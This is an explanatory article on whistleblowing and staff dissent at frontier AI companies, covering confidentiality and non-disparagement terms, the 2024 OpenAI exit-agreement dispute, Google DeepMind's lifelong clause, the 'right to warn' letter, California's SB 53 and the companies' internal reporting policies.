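# Whistleblowing and internal dissent at frontier AI companies

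## The kinds of objection and the routes open to staff

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their staff sometimes object to company decisions, for example because they think a model is unsafe, believe that managers have misreported a test result, or oppose a contract with a military customer. Some only raise the matter with a manager. Others have signed open letters, spoken to journalists or resigned.

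The subject reached a wide public in May 2024, when news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign broad promises of silence or lose equity they had already earned (Bullock and Arnold, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, 2025). OpenAI quickly apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. Within weeks, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about the risks of AI, and a bill to protect AI whistleblowers reached Congress the following year. What happens to someone who objects depends on a few legal terms and on what the person objects to.

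### The basic terms

A whistleblower is an insider who discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. An engineer who tells a regulator or her company's board that the company has hidden a safety incident is blowing the whistle. The usual academic definition comes from Near and Miceli's 1985 paper *Organizational Dissidence*. It covers former as well as current members of an organisation and any practice that is "illegal, immoral or illegitimate". The definition includes internal complaints, partly because a report to anyone shows the organisation that somebody knows. Some earlier writers counted only complaints to outsiders. Near and Miceli also include people whose job is to report faults, such as internal auditors, whose position is much like that of a safety researcher at an AI company.

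Internal dissent is open disagreement by staff with a company decision, whether or not they allege wrongdoing. A hundred engineers who petition their chief executive to drop a lawful defence contract are dissenting. If one of them also reports that the company lied to win the contract, that engineer is blowing the whistle as well.

Retaliation is dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or other harm that an employer imposes because someone raised a concern. The employer's reason is hard to prove. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she had opposed the release of a product and warned about risks to children. OpenAI denied any connection and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and her co-authors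 see a pattern in such cases but concede that almost nobody could prove this one was retaliation.

Most American staff are employed at will, which means their employer may dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid, or without giving a reason. For example, a manager can usually dismiss an engineer for complaining about product quality, but not for his race.

A protected disclosure is a report that is unlawful to punish because its content, recipient and manner all meet a law's conditions. It is one of the exceptions to at-will employment. Bullock and Arnold point out that American law protects railroad workers who report hazardous safety conditions and federal employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public. An engineer at a private AI company who sends a regulator a similar warning may have no such protection.

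### Four kinds of objection

Objections at frontier AI companies fall into four kinds, although a real complaint often mixes them.

One kind of objection is that the company is breaking the law. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to Tam's *United States*, a November 2026 summary of the American rules. An employee who learns that managers plan to conceal such an incident can report it as a breach of law.

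Staff may also object to a danger that no law yet forbids. Bullock and Arnold give a hypothetical example. A company trains a model that outperforms its competitors, and a routine internal evaluation then shows that users could, with a little effort, get the model to plan cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get round, and it misdescribes the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold think a prosecutor might find a charge that fits after a disaster, but they consider it highly uncertain whether the conduct would be illegal before one. On their 2025 reading of the law, an employee who lost her job for reporting the results in confidence to a government agency would probably have had no remedy.

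Broken company promises are a separate kind of objection, because a company can break a promise without breaking the law or creating great danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which a working group prepared at the governor's request, gives the example of a company that releases a model without following the procedure in its own safety policy, which may not violate any existing law. Breaking such promises can become illegal as legislatures turn them into legal duties, and California's rule on publishing safety frameworks is a step in that direction.

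The remaining kind of objection is to lawful uses that staff think are wrong, mainly military and surveillance contracts. The customer is legitimate, the company has the authority to sign, and the product may work as intended. Near and Miceli would put most such objections outside whistleblowing. In their account, an act is legitimate when members and society accept the organisation's authority to do it, and members who merely want to change a legitimate act are engaged in "some other form of dissidence". But they admit that illegitimacy depends on who is judging, so an engineer who believes a weapons contract is immoral could meet their definition of a whistleblower, though she would find it much harder to qualify under a statute.

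The kind of objection determines which routes are protected, because each protection is an exception to at-will employment and covers a limited subject. Bommasani and colleagues reduce the usual conditions to two: the report must concern an appropriate topic, and the person must follow the established reporting procedure. Reports of lawbreaking most easily meet the topic condition, since many statutes protect them. Sayidali and colleagues describe state law as a patchwork in which most statutes protect only reports of legal violations, with New York as the exception. Reports of a danger that no law forbids have little protection. California's SB 53 protects some safety disclosures, but only above a high threshold of harm. A report of a broken promise is protected only if it also concerns a breach of law or a danger of this kind.

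Staff who object to a lawful use have to rely on labour law, which protects concerted activity, meaning joint action by workers over their working conditions. The Astral Codex Ten post *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* explains that two employees acting together are enough to qualify. It adds that workers may strike over a matter unconnected with their workplace, but lose their protection against dismissal if they do.

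Legal protection can also depend on who receives the warning. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before Congress, would protect warnings of serious danger that staff give to government officials or to people inside the company. Bullock and Arnold note that it would probably not protect the same warning to a journalist or a watchdog group. They accept this limit because a broader law might let a disgruntled employee hand technical secrets to a competitor.

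### The routes

An objector seldom takes only one route. Near and Miceli observe that some people complain internally first and go public when nothing happens. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper about placing outside assessors within AI companies, recommends that those assessors follow a similar sequence, going first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to an independent oversight body, and in exceptional cases to the government. The table follows roughly that order, starting with the people closest to the objector.

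| Route | Who hears the concern | What the objector risks |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | The objector's immediate superior | Lost favour and worse assignments; the concern may stop there |
| Hotline | Compliance or legal staff, sometimes through an outside contractor | Exposure in spite of anonymity, if few people knew the facts |
| Board or safety committee | Directors, or the body that reviews releases | The anger of the managers whom the objector has bypassed |
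| Joint letter | Executives, and the public if the letter gets out | Identification as a signatory; dismissal, especially if the subject is not working conditions |
| Union | The employer, in negotiation | Hostility while organising; dismissal for strikes unrelated to working conditions |
| Regulator | A government agency | Dismissal, if the report falls outside the law's conditions |
| Outside evaluator | Independent assessors whom the company has let in | Dismissal for sharing confidential material |
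| Press | Journalists and then the public | Dismissal and a lawsuit over confidentiality; little or no statutory cover |
| Resignation | The employer, and others only if the leaver speaks | Salary, equity not yet earned, and access to information |

Companies promise to remove some of these risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Microsoft's assurance that employees may report concerns about its AI framework through existing channels, anonymously if they wish, and will be protected from retaliation. Contact with outside evaluators is harder to make safe, because it can be part of the job and still end in dismissal. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom said it was over how he communicated with an evaluator that OpenAI had brought in. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to Associated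 Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The middle column of the table may matter as much as the last one. Near and Miceli cite a 1981 survey of American federal employees in which about 80% chose the prospect of a result as one of the two most important reasons for reporting wrongdoing, against about 40% who chose protection from retaliation. Civil servants in 1981 differ greatly from AI researchers, so the figures are only suggestive, but they give some reason to doubt that a hotline with strong protections will attract many reports if staff think nobody reads them.

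The economist Albert Hirschman drew the distinction that separates the last row from the others. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he argued that people in a declining organisation can either leave (exit) or complain in the hope of repairing it (voice). The organisation learns more from voice, because a complaint comes with reasons and a departure may not. Voice also tends to weaken when exit is easy. In Hirschman's example, the parents who care most about quality are the first to move their children from a declining public school to private schools, so the school loses the people best placed to say what has gone wrong. A safety team could lose its most worried members in the same way. Hirschman argued that loyalty keeps people in place and makes them more likely to speak up. Later scholars of employment have doubted that this holds at work, where a loyal employee may keep quiet because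 a manager may take criticism for disloyalty. Critics have also pointed out that people can combine exit and voice, for example by resigning and publishing their reasons.

### What is unusual about these companies

Outsiders know little about how frontier AI companies work. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on openness. The average was 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about the measures taken against them. Bullock and Arnold argue that often only the people who helped build a model can identify its dangers. This makes staff unusually valuable sources, but it probably also makes them easy to trace, because only a few people may know a given fact.

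Much of the pay is in equity, meaning shares or similar rights that staff earn over several years. An ordinary employee who speaks out risks future wages, but in 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of vested (already earned) equity, according to Sayidali and colleagues, by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

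Scarce skills give an objector bargaining power. Near and Miceli expected an organisation to punish a whistleblower more readily when it depended on that person less, and frontier AI companies depend heavily on a small number of researchers. Astral Codex Ten puts the value of a good one at tens of millions of dollars and concludes that a dozen of them threatening to leave could force a negotiation without any help from the law. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, says companies fear that staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would hurt retention and hiring. Both writers advocate more pressure on the companies. The bargaining power they describe belongs to sought-after researchers acting in numbers, and much less to a contractor or a junior policy analyst, and it did not keep the three OpenAI researchers in their jobs.

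Because there is little regulation, no law forbids many of the serious dangers that worry staff. Tam describes federal policy as largely voluntary, with firmer duties in a few states, including New York, whose law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois, which will require yearly independent audits from 2028. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has been pending since May 2025. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious federal bills on frontier AI in early December, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. They say that one of these, which would require official approval before a release, would in effect formalise what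 the Trump administration already does. The government therefore has more influence over releases than the law suggests, but because that influence is informal, it gives an employee no law to cite.

Finally, these companies make public promises about safety, which give their staff a standard to hold them to. Near and Miceli expected people to judge a practice wrongful more readily when it conflicts with the organisation's declared values. In September 2026 OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has four commitments, including one to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding". In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah argue that OpenAI's conduct keeps contradicting such statements. All three help AI whistleblowers, so they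 are not neutral. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI says it remains committed to bringing in outside evaluators. Koch and his co-authors also cite OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who said he wanted to prevent a race towards AI systems that humans cannot monitor. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that its own documentation describes as harder to monitor. Pachocki had expressed a wish rather than made a commitment, so an employee who objected to the release on that ground would have had no broken promise to report.

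## What staff have signed

A researcher who joins a frontier AI company typically signs an employment contract, a confidentiality agreement and equity documents, usually before she has anything to object to. When she leaves, the company may ask her to sign another agreement, often in return for severance pay. Four kinds of terms in these documents can discourage her from speaking out.

### What the terms forbid

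A confidentiality agreement bars staff from disclosing non-public company information, such as an unreleased test result or a customer's plans. It usually still applies after they leave, but it doesn't stop them from criticising the company using public facts. Companies tend to define confidential information broadly, so employees often can't tell in advance whether a remark would breach the agreement, and the employer makes the first judgement. OpenAI dismissed the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. By his account, summarised in *OpenAI 8 the right to warn*, what he shared contained nothing secret and such sharing was normal at the company. OpenAI had not replied to that account when the post appeared.

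A non-disparagement clause bars criticism, even if it is true and based on public facts. If a company's published safety report shows that it skipped a test, a former employee who calls this reckless in a newspaper has kept to her confidentiality agreement, but she may have broken a non-disparagement clause. It can be hard to tell what counts as disparagement. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) quotes Sofia Liguori, a former Google DeepMind employee: "Criticism is not disparagement." Someone who agrees with Liguori still can't be sure that a court would.

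Equity terms create financial pressure because someone who leaves early gives up any unvested equity. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over AI safety two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Departing employees normally keep their vested equity, but a private company's shares have no open market, and holders may be able to sell only when the company lets them. Fortune's *‘I’m just stuck’* (2026) profiles a former OpenAI researcher with $700,000 of locked-up equity that he thinks is overvalued. Some terms also let the company cancel a former employee's vested equity, or exclude her from share sales, if she breaks a promise. The company can do this without going to court, and she would have to sue to get her equity back.

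Notice periods delay a resigning employee's departure, and non-competes bar leavers from joining a rival for some time afterwards, but neither forbids speech. Google DeepMind has kept some British staff from joining rivals for up to a year while paying them, according to HR Grapevine's *Google gives departing AI staff up to a year's paid leave* (2025). Even with pay, the wait is a disadvantage in a field that moves this fast. "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" one former employee asked, in TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that staff contacted him every week asking how to escape, though he had an interest in the matter because he was recruiting for a competitor.

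Google replied that its contracts were in line with the market and that it used non-competes selectively to protect legitimate interests. Selective use may encourage silence, because a researcher who hopes Google will waive her non-compete has a reason to leave on good terms. A researcher serving a long notice period is still an employee, so her employer can discipline her for what she says in public. TechRepublic notes that non-competes are unenforceable in California, where Google has its headquarters, but lawful in Britain if they are reasonable. Some researchers in Britain have considered moving to California for that reason.

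Bullock and Arnold think a court might well refuse to enforce some of these terms against a whistleblower, but they argue that the threat of a lawsuit could deter people anyway. Suppose a former engineer has $1 million at stake and her lawyer gives the company a 10% chance of winning. Her expected loss from speaking out is $100,000 before legal fees, and most of the benefit of her warning would go to other people. She may reasonably keep quiet even though she would probably win.

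### OpenAI's exit papers

OpenAI combined several of these terms. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported that she had seen the agreement OpenAI gave to departing staff. Besides the lifelong ban on criticism, it barred them from acknowledging that the agreement existed, according to the passage quoted by Willison. Departing staff could lose their vested equity if they refused to sign, or if they signed and later broke the terms.

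The threat depended on a line in the employment contract that staff had accepted years earlier. *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex employees*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the arrangement as the press had reported it. The contract required departing employees to sign a "general release" or give up their vested units. A general release is ordinarily a promise not to sue over past disputes, but OpenAI's also contained the lifelong non-disparagement clause. A new employee who read her contract closely would therefore not have learned that she was agreeing to future silence.

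One contributor to that discussion, who had not seen the contracts, thought the agreement almost completely unenforceable because contract law generally doesn't allow one side to impose new terms without giving something in return. People who had seen extracts still disagreed about what they meant. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024) read a "non-interference" clause as a ban on anything that might harm OpenAI's business. The former OpenAI researcher Jacob Hilton argued that it only stopped departing staff from taking away the company's business relationships, and the post was amended to say that Hilton might be right. According to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, some departing staff had a week to sign.

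Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. He wrote that the equity he put at risk, nearly $2 million, was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. He wanted to be free to criticise the company later, though he did not yet know what he would want to say, and he wasn't sure the sacrifice had been worth it. Refusing preserved only his freedom to criticise, because he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining. OpenAI eventually let him keep the equity, as he confirmed that May, according to *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*.

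Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the day after Piper's report. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his post, which said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Piper then published documents that cast doubt on the second claim. According to Business Insider, Altman had signed papers in April 2023 that set up the holding company for OpenAI's equity and gave OpenAI sweeping powers over former employees' holdings. His signature doesn't prove that he had read those passages, but the threat was in the founding documents for staff equity, so a careless template for departing staff can't fully explain it.

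OpenAI then wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It said it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms and would remove them from its standard exit papers. It also released former staff from existing non-disparagement promises, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them.

It's hard to know how many people the papers had silenced. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left, but quoted reasons from only two, Kokotajlo and Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team. The others may have felt bound by the papers or had nothing they wanted to say. Some leavers may have signed without noticing the clause, and suing a safety researcher would have looked terrible for OpenAI. But Kokotajlo took the threat seriously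 and expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US investment markets regulator, about OpenAI's agreements with staff. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, included non-disparagement terms with no exception for reports to the SEC, and made staff waive the rewards the law offers whistleblowers. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy safeguarded the right to make protected disclosures and that it had already changed its exit papers.

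An SEC rule forbids anyone to impede reports of possible securities violations to the agency, including through a confidentiality agreement. A company can break the rule without enforcing its agreement. In 2015 the SEC fined the contractor KBR $130,000 over a confidentiality statement used in internal investigations, although the agency knew of no employee the statement had stopped from reporting. The rule has limited use for AI safety concerns because it covers a report about a dangerous model only if the report also involves a possible securities violation, such as misleading investors about the model.

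### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees published the "right to warn" letter. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six of the thirteen withheld their names. They asked companies that develop advanced AI to accept four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that bar criticism over risk-related concerns, and will not punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
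2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise such concerns in public, provided that they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against staff who publish risk-related confidential information after other procedures have failed.

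OpenAI had largely conceded the first point, at least on paper, before the letter came out. The fourth is much harder to accept, because a company would have to tolerate a leak whenever an employee had reasonable grounds to think that the other channels didn't work. The signatories answered that staff should not have to keep quiet indefinitely if a company never builds a working channel. They accepted that a company could object to such leaks once it had an adequate anonymous process. The dispute is therefore partly about who decides whether a process is adequate.

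### Google DeepMind's lifelong clause

Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, signed a confidentiality agreement in 2024 that contained a lifelong ban on criticism. The company was still using the ban in British contracts two years later. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, which draws on the Washington Post, gives the fullest account of the case. Kirsch said that the clause "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for protected disclosures. He raised this in a formal protected disclosure in September 2026 and says nothing changed.

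Kirsch resigned in October over Google's military work and posted the clause on X on 21 October. The same day the BBC published an interview with Liguori, who had resigned for similar reasons and said she was ignoring her own lifelong clause. Current staff in Britain then checked their contracts, and some found the same wording. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984".

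On 30 October a Google executive told staff internally that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently updated its terms for new hires, removing the part of the clause that continued after employment. The spokesperson also told NDTV that Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". Google didn't say when it changed the terms for new hires, so that change may have come before Kirsch's post. But the promise not to enforce the clause came nine days after the publicity began, and a formal disclosure had apparently achieved nothing in the preceding month.

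A new recruit's ban now ends when she leaves, but a colleague who joined in 2024 may still have a lifelong ban in her contract and only an executive's assurance that Google won't use it. OpenAI, by contrast, had written to its former employees and released most of them. Staff told the Washington Post that they wanted Google to remove the clause from existing contracts too, which would give them legal certainty. Google didn't commit to that on 3 November. By 1 December it was looking to amend existing contracts retroactively, according to Steinhorn, who spoke to Liguori and two current employees but quotes no statement from Google on the point.

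One employee doubted that the clause was enforceable, but thought that if it wasn't, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, likewise describes staff as frightened into silence. The evidence that staff are silenced is mixed. Kirsch and Liguori both spoke out despite their contracts, though only after resigning, and the employees who talked to the Washington Post did so anonymously. Google says staff can raise concerns through dedicated internal channels. Paul (2026), in *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*, also quotes its assurance that strict policies prevent retaliation.

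### Contracts at other companies

Steinhorn reports that Liguori looked into the other companies and found no frontier AI company with a clause as restrictive. Companies rarely publish their contracts, so outsiders mostly learn about them from leaks and from statements made under pressure.

Anthropic made such a statement in July 2024, after former employees' agreements came up on the forum LessWrong. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms into severance agreements and into some employment contracts outside the United States. Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, he added, an important difference from OpenAI. He conceded that the practice conflicted with the company's mission and said Anthropic had been removing the terms since June. Anyone who had signed them was free to say so, he wrote, and the company would not enforce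 them against people raising safety concerns. That left some doubt about whether it might enforce them against criticism on other subjects, such as military contracts.

Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would drop non-competes for its American staff, except the most senior. It also said its American separation agreements would no longer stop workers from disclosing conduct they believed to be illegal discrimination, harassment, retaliation or wage violations, a list that does not include warnings about a dangerous model.

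Meta has enforced a non-disparagement clause. In March 2025 an emergency arbitrator ordered Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, to stop promoting her memoir *Careless People* because of a severance agreement she had signed in 2017. The arbitrator did not have to decide whether her allegations, which Meta called false or out of date, were true. Wynn-Williams worked on policy, years before the current AI race, but an AI researcher with a similar severance agreement could face the same procedure. Arbitration is private and can be quick, so a company's reluctance to sue in public protects staff less than is usually assumed.

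### Reading the papers

An employee who wants to know what she may say would do best to read her documents in the order she received them, because later ones often rely on earlier ones. At OpenAI, the danger could be seen only by reading the employment contract, the equity documents and the exit agreement together.

| Paper | When it arrives | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Employment contract | Before the first day | Length of notice; any non-compete; any ban on criticism, and whether it outlasts the job; any duty to sign something on leaving |
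| Confidentiality agreement | Usually with the contract | How widely it defines confidential information; exceptions for reports to authorities; a ban on criticism among the secrecy terms, as in Kirsch's |
| Equity documents | With each grant | Vesting dates; any power to cancel vested equity or prevent its sale |
| Staff policies | During the job, often with changes | Who must approve contact with journalists or outside evaluators |
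| Separation agreement | On leaving | What she receives for signing; what refusal would cost; new bans on criticism; secrecy about the agreement itself; the deadline |

The most important wording in any of these documents is a carve-out, an exception that leaves employees free to make certain disclosures. A good one lets the employee report suspected lawbreaking to any government agency without telling the company first or asking its permission. It should apply to the non-disparagement clause as well as the confidentiality terms, and it should let the employee keep any reward for reporting.

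The law sometimes supplies exceptions that a contract lacks. In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act voids any contract term to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure, and California's SB 53 bars contracts that stop covered employees from making certain safety reports. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if Congress passes it, would stop contracts from waiving the rights it creates. But an employee who reads only her contract won't learn about these exceptions, so a contract that omits them can deter her from reporting even when the law protects her.

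American trade secrets law contains an exception of this kind for everyone with access to a company's secrets, including contractors. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person cannot be held civilly or criminally liable under federal or state trade secrets law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal. An engineer who suspects that managers have concealed a safety incident from California's authorities could therefore show the relevant records to her own lawyer and ask whether the company has broken the law, without first having to prove that it has.

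The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to a journalist, a foreign regulator or an independent evaluator. It also doesn't cover reports of a danger that the employee believes to be lawful, or excuse her for breaking into files. Because it concerns liability for trade secrets, it doesn't by itself protect her job or rule out every claim for breach of contract. The Act requires employers to give notice of the immunity in their confidentiality agreements, either in the text or by pointing to a policy that explains it. An employer that leaves out the notice can still sue, but it can't recover punitive damages or legal fees from that employee under the Act.

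## Raising a concern inside the company

Most people who report wrongdoing tell their employer first. About 75% of the whistleblowers behind successful cases at the SEC in 2021 had done so, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The initiative is a nonprofit that advises staff at AI companies and campaigns for the companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

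Employees at frontier AI companies usually first raise a concern in a meeting or in a message to their manager, and that is often enough to resolve it. A formal channel matters when the manager is at fault or has heard the objection and overruled it. Companies could choose whether to offer a formal channel until January 2026, when California began requiring the largest to do so.

### California's minimum

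The duty comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. It binds a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Such a company must provide "a reasonable internal process" that works as follows:

- A covered employee can disclose information to the company anonymously. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone.
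- She must believe in good faith that the information indicates one of two things. Either the company's activities present a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or the company has broken the Act's rules on transparency.
- The company must send her a monthly update on the status of its investigation and on the actions it has taken in response.
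- At least once a quarter, the company must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors. If she has accused an officer or director of wrongdoing, this duty doesn't apply to that person.

A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. An employee needs only good faith to file an internal report, but the Act protects her from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause to believe" what she reports. Someone with an honest but poorly founded suspicion can therefore use the channel properly and still lack the Act's protection.

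In a hypothetical case, Maria tests whether new models can carry out cyberattacks without human help. Shortly before a release, the model breaks into a simulated company network in one test run. Her team leader leaves that run out of the results, and the company states in its published safety report that no test found this ability.

1. On 3 February Maria files a report through the company's anonymous web form. She alleges that the published statement is false, which would break the Act, and that the head of research, who is an officer of the company, knew about the missing run.
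2. The company chooses an investigator. The Act doesn't say who this should be, so it could be a lawyer whose own manager is a colleague of the head of research. The investigator asks Maria, through the form, for the log of the run. Only four people had access to it, so sending it would help the company to work out who she is.
3. By early March she receives her first monthly update. It tells her that the investigator has interviewed the team leader. The Act sets no minimum of detail.
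4. By the end of March the company shares her disclosure and its response with its officers and directors. It has no duty to include the head of research, but the Act doesn't forbid anyone to tell him, and the executives who work with him every day receive the file.
5. In early April the second update informs her that the run was invalid, because a configuration error had given the model a password. The company closes the case.

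The explanation may be true, but if Maria remembers a second run without the error, the Act gives her no right to appeal inside the company. It also sets no deadline for finishing an investigation and doesn't require the company to publish how many such reports it receives. She can still go to the state's Attorney General.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has the most detailed public policy. The company says it opened an anonymous reporting service, the Integrity Line, in April 2024, a month before the scandal over its exit agreements. That October it became the first frontier AI company to publish its policy on raising concerns. The three-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) told staff they could go to a manager, human resources, the legal team or the Integrity Line.

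The current version of OpenAI (2026), dated 12 January 2026, sets out different procedures for misconduct and AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, or creating a health and safety risk in the workplace. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and passes the report to one of its investigation teams, typically from compliance, employee relations or security. It may also notify the board's Audit Committee if the allegation is serious. The reporter should get an update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances. In cases such as harassment or retaliation, OpenAI may contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the case to ask whether anyone has retaliated.

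OpenAI defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, third parties or society. It expects staff to raise these in ordinary research and launch discussions first, but they can go to the Compliance team or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance then consults subject experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. If so, it can leave the decision alone; otherwise, it can take the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body that reviews model risks) or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this process is "not considered a formal investigation", and the deadlines of two and 30 days don't apply to it. The person who raised the concern hears when the review has ended.

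The boundary between the two procedures is hard to draw. OpenAI gives non-compliance with its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous model abilities, as an example of an AI safety concern, but it classes an *intentional* violation of its policies on safe development as misconduct. An engineer who sees that colleagues skipped a required test rarely knows whether they did so intentionally. She should get a formal investigation if she alleges intent, but if she reports only the missing test, Compliance may check only that the right people approved the release.

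Contractors can also use the policy, but OpenAI asks them to go to their own employer first unless the matter concerns OpenAI employees or is an emergency. OpenAI says it has no access to technical data that would identify an anonymous reporter. Staff cannot check this themselves, so the policy falls short of the verifiable process that the "right to warn" letter asked for.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's whistleblowing policy was still private in November 2025, according to survey answers in *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. In December Anthropic published the part of the policy that covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. AIWI welcomed the publication, noting that no scandal or regulator had forced it, but pointed out that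 Anthropic kept its rules for other misconduct and other violations of law in separate, unpublished policies.

Anthropic lists three channels for safety concerns: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting improvements, and an anonymous channel for suspected breaches of the scaling policy. At first the anonymous reports went through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool, to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, held that post at the time. Reports about the officer went to Anthropic's president. In a revision posted in March 2026, Anthropic added more channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

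Anthropic's current rules, in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), let staff choose who receives a report. The choices include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. Without that choice, the officer, who also approves decisions to develop and release models, could be the first to read a complaint about his own decision. If the report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a member of the board. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, record its findings and update the board every quarter on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. It must notify the board promptly of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk, and it may tell the public.

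Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect directors and, over time, appoint a majority of the board. An employee who reports a concern might therefore reach a director chosen by the trust. However, the scaling policy doesn't require the recipient to be a director the trust chose, or even one who is independent of management. The trust receives regular briefings about Anthropic's risk reports, but the policy doesn't make it a recipient of staff complaints.

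Anthropic shares the full text of its risk reports with at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. These employees can compare the internal versions with what the company tells the public. Before July 2026, the company's policy promised the full text to everyone with regular clearance.

Anthropic has two safety frameworks. It treats its scaling policy as a voluntary promise and uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53, so a breach of the second can violate California law. An employee should work out which framework her complaint concerns, because the anonymous channel that Anthropic describes is for the scaling policy.

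### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies for raising concerns by late January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell who receives or investigates reports at these companies, although SB 53 requires any of them that meet its thresholds to offer covered employees an anonymous reporting process.

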